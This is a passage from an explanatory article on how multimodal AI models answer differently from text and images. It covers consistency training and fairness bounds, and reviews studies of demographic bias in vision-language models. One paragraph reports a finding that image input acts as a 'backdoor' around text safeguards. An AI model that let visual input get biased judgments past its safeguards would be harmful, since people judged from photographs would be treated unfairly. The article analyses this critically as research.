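In the last layer, the answer directions identified the model's own choice 93.7% to 99.7% of the time. Disagreement was harder to predict: the classifier, using everything that remained after step 3, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

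Cho and Park then shifted *h* about three quarters of the way through the network. The largest shifts along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Shifts along the disagreement directions changed hardly any answers, no more than shifts along random directions did.

They also took questions that a model answered the same way from both inputs and shifted *h* along the answer directions. Shifting it for only one modality made 77% to 100% of the answers disagree, while applying the same shift to both made only 5% to 25% disagree.

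The later layers use the answer directions to choose the letter. If both vectors favour B, shifting only one towards C will make the answers differ, while shifting both will keep them the same. The disagreement directions may instead reflect something like the question's difficulty. Hard questions lead to more disagreement, so a signal of difficulty helps predict it, but changing that signal after the answer has formed does not make the question harder.

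Cho and Park scaled each shift to the natural spread of the vectors along the directions being tested, which favours the answer directions in this comparison. In one condition, the spread was 7.24 along the answer directions and 0.84 along the disagreement directions, so the shift along the answer directions was nearly nine times as long. A much longer shift along the disagreement directions might have some effect.

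The experiment shows one way to create disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the answer vectors move apart without intervention. The disagreement classifier needs the vectors from both the image and the text, so it can't detect disagreement when a user has only one of them.

### Training for consistency, and what it can cost

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to inputs that should have the same answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images and their rotated copies. Its method, ConsistRoll, builds on a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question several times and a program checks the answers. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

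ConsistRoll takes half of the answers from the original image and half from the rotated one, and pairs them up. Each correct answer earns 1 point, and each answer in a pair earns another 0.5 if both are correct and match. The bonus doesn't apply to questions with words such as "left" or "clockwise", because rotating the image could change the right answer.

Zou and colleagues prove in a lemma that making a model consistent need not lower its average accuracy. They replace the answer distribution for each view of a question with the average of the distributions for all views. If the views are text and image, with distributions P and Q, both distributions become (P + Q)/2, and the distance between them is 0. A model that was right with probability *p* from text and *q* from the image is now right with probability (*p* + *q*)/2 from either, so its average accuracy is unchanged.

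The lemma shows only that such distributions exist, not that training will find them. It also protects the average over the forms rather than the accuracy of each form. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.9 from text and 0.5 from the image. There are several ways to remove the gap:

| | Right from text | Right from image | Gap | Expected ConsistRoll reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
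| Before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.925 |
| Raise the image to the level of the text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.305 |
| Average the two | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.945 |
| Lower the text to the level of the image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.625 |

Training that penalises only the distance between the distributions does not favour any of the three solutions over the others. It would not penalise even a model that ignores its input.

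ConsistRoll's expected reward is (*p* + *q*)/2 + 0.5 × *pq*, so making the text answers worse lowers it. The reward still slightly favours equal accuracy. In this example, it is higher when both forms have an accuracy of 0.69 than when one has 0.90 and the other 0.50, even though the average accuracy is slightly lower.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly from only one of the two views on 135 of 754 geometry questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 120, and ConsistRoll reduced it to 94. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average maths score was 50.6% after ordinary training and 52.8% with ConsistRoll. When ConsistRoll's bonus required only that the answers match, right or wrong, the score was 50.3%. The size of ConsistRoll's advantage is uncertain, since five other weights for the bonus gave scores of only 51.0% to 51.5%.

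Self-distillation can narrow the gap between text and image accuracy by making text answers worse. After training on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on that benchmark fell from 7.4 points to 0.5. Its image accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%, so its text accuracy must have fallen from 78.4% to at most 72.2%. This drop accounts for about nine tenths of the narrowing, although Sun and colleagues report that all models maintained or improved their text performance. InternVL3-8B, trained in the same way, improved on both, from 59.8% to 74.0% with text and from 33.9% to 72.5% with images.

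## What a small gap shows about fairness

Suppose a college uses a multimodal model to decide which applicants to interview, and some applicants paste their letters into a form while others upload photographs of their letters. A small cross-modal gap supports the claim that the format makes no difference to anyone's chances, though with some important limits. It is no evidence that the model treats men and women alike, because a model can favour men just as strongly when it reads images as when it reads text.

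### Similar cases, similar answers

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea of treating like cases alike a precise form, individual fairness. Their definition starts from a metric *d*, which states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (completely different). The model M gives each person a distribution over outcomes. It is fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

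TV(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose two loan applicants are 0.10 apart. If one gets the better offer with probability 0.70, the other must get it with a probability between 0.60 and 0.80. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links this definition to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency".

The same condition applies to two forms of one letter. If the typed letter and its photograph carry the same information, the distance between them is 0, so the model must give both the same distribution. The cross-modal gap measures how far a model falls short of this standard on average.

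Dwork and colleagues' condition is stricter than a small average gap because it must hold for every pair. With an average gap of 0.02, 2% of applicants can still get opposite decisions from the image and from the text.

The metric has to come from outside the model. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The choice is easy for a legible picture of a typed letter, but for a blurred scan someone has to decide how much the answers may differ because of the blur. *The Fairness Field Guide* adds that the definition only compares similar people, so it places little restriction on how a model treats people whom the metric puts far apart.

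The definition also allows distances other than total variation, and the paper considers the largest ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to any outcome. If no answer may be more than 1.1 times as likely from one form as from the other, the total variation distance is at most 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. The ratio also detects large relative changes in rare answers, which total variation can miss, so it suits a college concerned about a rare but serious outcome, such as an accusation of fraud.

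### Limits on accuracy, refusals and errors

A small gap does guarantee that several familiar rates stay close together. For each item *x*, let E_x be the set of answers that count as correct. The accuracy from text is the average of P_x(E_x), and the accuracy from images is the average of Q_x(E_x). Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any event, so for every item

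|P_x(E_x) − Q_x(E_x)| ≤ TV(P_x, Q_x)

Averaging both sides over the data distribution gives

|text accuracy − image accuracy| ≤ average of |P_x(E_x) − Q_x(E_x)| ≤ gap(D)

The first step holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in the overall accuracies but not in an average of absolute values.

Nothing in the proof requires E_x to contain correct answers. If it contains all refusals, the refusal rates differ by at most the gap, provided the gap counts refusals as an outcome. If it contains all wrong answers, the same goes for the error rates. Suppose the gap is 0.03, and the model answers 91% of the questions correctly from text and refuses 1% of them. From images, its accuracy must lie between 88% and 94%, and it refuses at most 4%. Even this small gap leaves room for four times as many refusals. Measured refusal rates do differ between text and image input, though not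 always in the same direction, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*

Some error rates apply to only part of the data, such as how often the college's model rejects a qualified applicant. That rate can differ between image and text by at most the gap among qualified applicants. If they make up 20% of all applicants and the overall gap is 0.03, the difference can be as large as 15 percentage points.

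Rates calculated only over the cases where the model gave a particular answer have no such limit. Suppose the model checks 1,000 letters for forgery. It flags ten from the text, all forged. It flags the same ten from the images, plus ten genuine ones. Only ten of the 1,000 answers changed, so the gap is 0.01, but the share of flagged letters that are forged fell from 100% to 50%.

Dwork and colleagues seem to overlook this problem in a related result about groups. They state that if two groups' outcome distributions are at most ε apart, a person with a given outcome is equally likely, within ε, to belong to either group. But suppose a model flags 1% of one group and nobody in another group of the same size. The distributions are only 0.01 apart, yet everyone it flags belongs to the first group.

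### Consistent answers that are still bad

A model has a gap of 0 if it rejects every applicant, invites every applicant, or tosses a fair coin for each one regardless of the letter. Dwork and colleagues point out that a model can always satisfy their condition by giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes. They therefore add a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is for each person, and look for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. A published gap likewise needs a second measure alongside it, most obviously accuracy in each form.

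A model can also use its input and still be wrong in both formats. If it misapplies the college's entry requirements, it may reject the same qualified applicants from text and from images, so its consistency does not help them.

*Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comparative from non-comparative fairness. Comparative fairness requires treating like cases alike. A model can be unfair in the non-comparative sense by being inaccurate, arbitrary or inscrutable, even if it treats everyone alike. The cross-modal gap measures only comparative fairness. An applicant whom the coin rejects cannot complain that the format of her letter counted against her, but she can object that the decision was arbitrary.

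A small gap can also reverse a decision near a tie. If the college invites an applicant whenever the model's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5, an applicant whose probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49 is no longer invited. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition still holds after any further processing, even random processing, of an answer drawn from the model's probabilities. Their result doesn't cover the college's rule, which uses the probabilities themselves.

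How many decisions can flip depends on how close they are. Suppose the most probable answer from the text leads the next one by a margin *m*. Changing the form can lower the leader's probability by at most the total variation distance, and raise any other answer's by at most the same amount. The order can therefore change only if the distance is at least *m*/2. Since the distances average to the gap, the share of items with a distance of at least *m*/2 is at most

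2 × gap / *m*

With a gap of 0.02, decisions with a margin of 0.40 or more can flip on at most 10% of items. For margins of 0.04 or more, the limit is 100%, so the gap doesn't rule out flips on every item. Anyone who uses the most probable answer should measure the gap at temperature 0.

A large gap between whole replies can be harmless. The model might reply "Yes, invite her" to typed letters and "Invite" to photographs, and each applicant would still get the same decision either way. But the wording may matter if applicants see the replies. A model that explains its rejections to people who type and gives one-word rejections to people who upload photographs treats the two groups differently, even when the decisions match.

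### From forms of input to groups of people

A *group disparity* is the difference in how often a model gives some outcome to two groups of people. Let E be an invitation to an interview. Write P_men(E) for the share of men whom the model invites when it reads text and Q_men(E) for the share when it reads images, and use the same notation for women. Then

text disparity = P_men(E) − P_women(E)

image disparity = Q_men(E) − Q_women(E)

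Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

image disparity − text disparity = [Q_men(E) − P_men(E)] − [Q_women(E) − P_women(E)]

Each bracket compares the two forms within one group. By the argument used for accuracy, neither bracket can be larger in size than that group's cross-modal gap. Therefore

|image disparity − text disparity| ≤ gap for men + gap for women

If the gaps are 0.02 and 0.03 and the model favours men by 1 point when it reads text, its disparity on images lies between 6 points in favour of men and 4 points in favour of women.

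This result limits how much the disparity changes, but the disparity itself can still be large. Four invented cases illustrate this. The table gives the smallest gaps consistent with the invitation rates.

| | Invited from text (men, women) | Invited from images (men, women) | Gaps (men, women) | Disparity, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias carries over | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 0, 0 | 20 to 20 points |
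| Images hurt both groups | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 to 0 |
| Images hurt only women | 50%, 50% | 50%, 40% | 0, 0.10 | 0 to 10 points |
| Images help men and hurt women | 50%, 50% | 55%, 45% | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 to 10 points |

In the top row, the model treats the two forms identically and favours men by 20 points in both. When the gaps are small, the disparity between groups is similar in both forms, whether the model is biased or fair. If the disparity from text is 20 points and the two groups' gaps add up to 0.05, an auditor can conclude that the disparity from images is at least 15 points without running a separate bias test on images. In the second row, the gaps are large, but the model invites both groups equally often from either form.

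The calculation requires the gap for each group. If women make up 10% of the applicants, the disparity can differ by 20 points between text and images even when the overall gap is 0.02.

Individual fairness carries over in the same way. Take two people, *x* and *y*, and suppose that the model meets Dwork and colleagues' condition for them when it reads text. Because total variation satisfies the triangle inequality,

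TV(Q_x, Q_y) ≤ TV(Q_x, P_x) + TV(P_x, P_y) + TV(P_y, Q_y) ≤ TV(P_x, Q_x) + d(x, y) + TV(P_y, Q_y)

If the model keeps its outputs for two people within the permitted distance when it reads text, then when it reads images it can exceed that distance by at most the sum of the two people's cross-modal distances. Checking whether it meets the condition from text requires comparing its outputs for different people.

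A disparity of zero would not prove fairness either. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an employer who interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but does not try to choose the strongest ones. The invitation rates match, but the employer may later use the poor results as an excuse to stop inviting minority candidates.

Individual fairness also doesn't rule out a large disparity between groups. In another of their examples, people fall into two clusters under a credit metric, nearly identical within each cluster and far apart between them. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. A bank that shows its better loan only to the high-credit cluster satisfies individual fairness, but 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority see that loan, a disparity of 80 percentage points.

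The paper proves a general limit that explains this number. The largest disparity a model can have while meeting the condition is the Earthmover distance between the two groups. This is the average distance *d* between partners when the members of the two groups are paired to make that average as small as possible. The pairing is another coupling, of people instead of answers. In the loan example, at least 80% of the pairs must contain one person from each cluster, and the distance between them is close to 1.

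Group unfairness and individual unfairness may also be hard to predict from each other in practice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between the two in *MMDT*, a broad test of multimodal models.

### Evidence from pictures of people

An early experiment on the modality gap and fairness concerned embeddings rather than answers. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors further apart, raising the embedding gap from 0.82 to 0.97. They then had the model match photographs of faces to labels, some of them insulting, such as labels for criminals or animals. With the wider gap, CLIP chose an insulting label less often for every racial group in the test, so a smaller embedding gap is not automatically fairer. Although this reduced one kind of harm, it does not establish that the groups became more equal, since a rate can fall for everyone while the differences between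 groups remain.

The most direct test for a model that answers questions is to present the same people to it as images and as text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with GPT-4o in *Edu-MMBias*. In their behavioural test, the model chooses between two students who have equivalent qualifications and differ in one attribute, such as race. A choice that fits the suspected bias scores 1, the opposite choice 0 and a refusal 0.5. The severity of the bias is the distance between the average score and 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. In a second test, of associations, the model sorts a student into a category and reports its confidence, and severity is measured on the same scale.

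| Attribute | Associations, text | Associations, images | Choices, text | Choices, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Social and economic status | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

Without refusals, a severity of 0.187 means that the model made the favoured choice 68.7% of the time. With text descriptions, it did so about 51% of the time. The severity from images was statistically significant for race, status and health, but no severity from text was.

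These figures also set a lower limit on the cross-modal gap. For race, the average score must have moved by at least 0.178 between text and images, which is also the minimum gap for these choices if the two forms were properly matched and the model's replies followed the required format. The gap could be much larger, because severity ignores direction. A model that favours one group by 0.2 from text and the other by 0.2 from images has the same severity both times, even though its average score has changed by 0.4.

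Li and colleagues conclude that images act as a "backdoor" around safeguards that work for text. Their results fit this explanation but also fit others. For example, refusals count as neutral, so if GPT-4o declined to choose between students more often when the text named their race, that alone would make its answers to text look less biased.

Another possible explanation is the pictures, which DALL-E 3 generated. To show that a student is poor or in bad health, a picture has to use clothes, posture or surroundings, and the generator may add stereotypes of its own. Reviewers removed 10.5% of the candidate pictures, about one in seven of those removed because of explicit stereotypes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that subtler ones may remain. If the matching description only names the attribute, the picture gives the model extra cues. Most models in the study favoured students from poorer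 backgrounds, so the bias did not always run against the disadvantaged.

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts in samples from four earlier bias benchmarks. They avoided these refusals by using tasks unrelated to the person in the picture. In one task, the user attaches a portrait and asks for a short story about an imaginary person. Another model then lists the character's job, education, income and other attributes.

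Their bias score also uses total variation distance, but it compares groups of users, not forms of input. For each job, it measures how far the split between men's and women's stories is from even, on a scale from 0 to 100. With two groups, this is the difference between their shares. If 64% of the mechanics appear in stories for men and 36% in stories for women, the score for that job is 28. The overall score averages over jobs and other attributes.

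Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.32 when it received portraits, while text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.43 when it received a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman" instead. Hirota and colleagues conclude that images bring out stronger bias than text does. But the two scores come from different models, so the difference could equally come from the additional training that turned a language model into a multimodal one, a possibility they also mention. Giving the typed sentence to Qwen2.5-VL-7B as well would separate the two effects.

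The scores may also be too high, and by more for some models than for others. A job that appears in only one story scores 100 regardless of how the model usually behaves, so a model that invents more varied characters will look more biased unless the calculation leaves out rare jobs. For scale, an added instruction not to judge people by their appearance lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 27.32 to 25.22.

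In *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, an undated preprint, Chen, Cai and colleagues tested each of 28 models twice on questions about two people, once with a picture of the people and once with a blank picture, using the same typed text. Most models gave more biased answers with the real picture. However, the blank-picture version leaves out the information about the people instead of giving it in text, so the experiment measures how a model reacts to seeing who the people are, not how its answers differ between images and text.

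The same preprint shows how a model can seem unbiased because it does not answer. When the typed text made the right answer clear, GPT-4o gave it only 24.5% of the time, largely because it often chose "Unknown" instead. Its answers followed the stereotype in 11.2% of the relevant cases. A model that always chose "Unknown" would be useless, but it would reduce that figure to 0 and have no cross-modal gap or group disparity.

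### Changing only the face

Ordinary photographs of men and women differ in more than gender, because clothes, backgrounds and lighting vary too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, reduced this problem by editing real photographs:

1. Collect eight photographs for each of six occupations, such as nurse, lawyer and chief executive.
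2. Have an image model edit each face to show five races and two genders, which makes 480 pictures. Keep the clothes, pose, background and lighting as they are.
3. Show a model two versions of the same photograph and ask which person earns more, is better educated or would feel safer to approach. Ask again with the order reversed, and keep the answer only if the model picks the same person.
4. In a separate test, combine each portrait with a short biography and ask for a salary. Every face gets the same set of biographies.

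The disparities persisted across the five models. In the pairs, models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. In the salary test, changing only the face could change the recommended amount. The effect was strongest for chief executives, for whom some models recommended much lower salaries when the face was not White. In other occupations, the differences between races were smaller or reversed, so a single figure for a model's bias would be misleading.

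Controlling the scene changed the measured disparities. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate salary brackets and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each group's answers with the overall distribution. The divergence for Middle Eastern faces was about twelve times as large in an earlier collection of ordinary photographs as in the edited ones, and for Black faces it was about five times as large. Much of the apparent response to race in ordinary photographs may therefore be a response to something else in the picture. But on questions about education, the divergence for Black faces was about twice as large with the edited photographs, so an uncontrolled scene can also hide a disparity.

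Chen and colleagues warn that the edits can alter a person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar, and that 48 source photographs can't represent all workplaces. They also discarded 19.2% of the paired comparisons, mostly because a model refused to choose. If a model refuses more often for some groups than for others, leaving out the refusals hides a difference in treatment. They found only modest differences between races in how many answers remained, but larger ones on the safety question.

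This design gives cleaner evidence about how models treat people in photographs than comparing unrelated pictures does. It compares images with images, so it measures group disparity but not the cross-modal gap.

### Whether a description can match a photograph

Measuring both would require a text that matches the portrait. A phrase such as "a 30-year-old Black woman" leaves out most of what a portrait shows, and it also states an age and a race that the model would otherwise have to infer from the image.

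The portrait and the description only have to be equivalent for the question asked, though. Suppose the question is what salary to offer, and the biography already contains everything that should count. If appearance should not influence the salary, the two are equivalent for this question, however much they differ otherwise. Neither should change the answer the model would give from the biography alone, so any difference between the two answers is a fault in the model.

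Whether a gap between image and text answers is unfair depends on what the model is meant to do. An ideal predictor of what employers actually pay would use a person's visible race and gender wherever actual pay differs between groups. It would therefore give different answers from a portrait that shows someone's gender and a text that omits it, and this gap would be correct for a forecast. For an adviser meant to judge only the biography, the same gap would be an error. Data can't determine which standard applies. Someone has to decide which differences between people are relevant, and Dwork and colleagues want that decision made public. Hirota and colleagues make such a decision when they count a difference in the characters' jobs as bias but exclude a difference in the characters' gender, which they regard as possible personalisation.

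One can avoid the problem by leaving out faces altogether. Take typed applications in which the applicant's name is the only sign of gender, and render each one as an image. Then make a second copy of everything with the name changed. The text and the image now contain the same sign of gender, and one model can answer all four versions. Suppose it invites applicants at these invented rates:

| | Typed | Rendered as an image | Change |
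|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 62% | 61% | −1 point |
| Woman's name | 60% | 53% | −7 points |
| Disparity | 2 points | 8 points | +6 points |

The disparity grows by 6 points, and the gaps for the two groups are at least 0.01 and 0.07. As with accuracy, one answer per version is enough if there are many applications. If each of the four cells had its own set of about 1,100 applications, the standard error of the 6-point change would be about 3 points. Using the same applications in all four cells would usually make it smaller. The test covers only what a model infers from names, so a college that asks applicants for photographs would still need edited portraits to find out how the model responds to faces.
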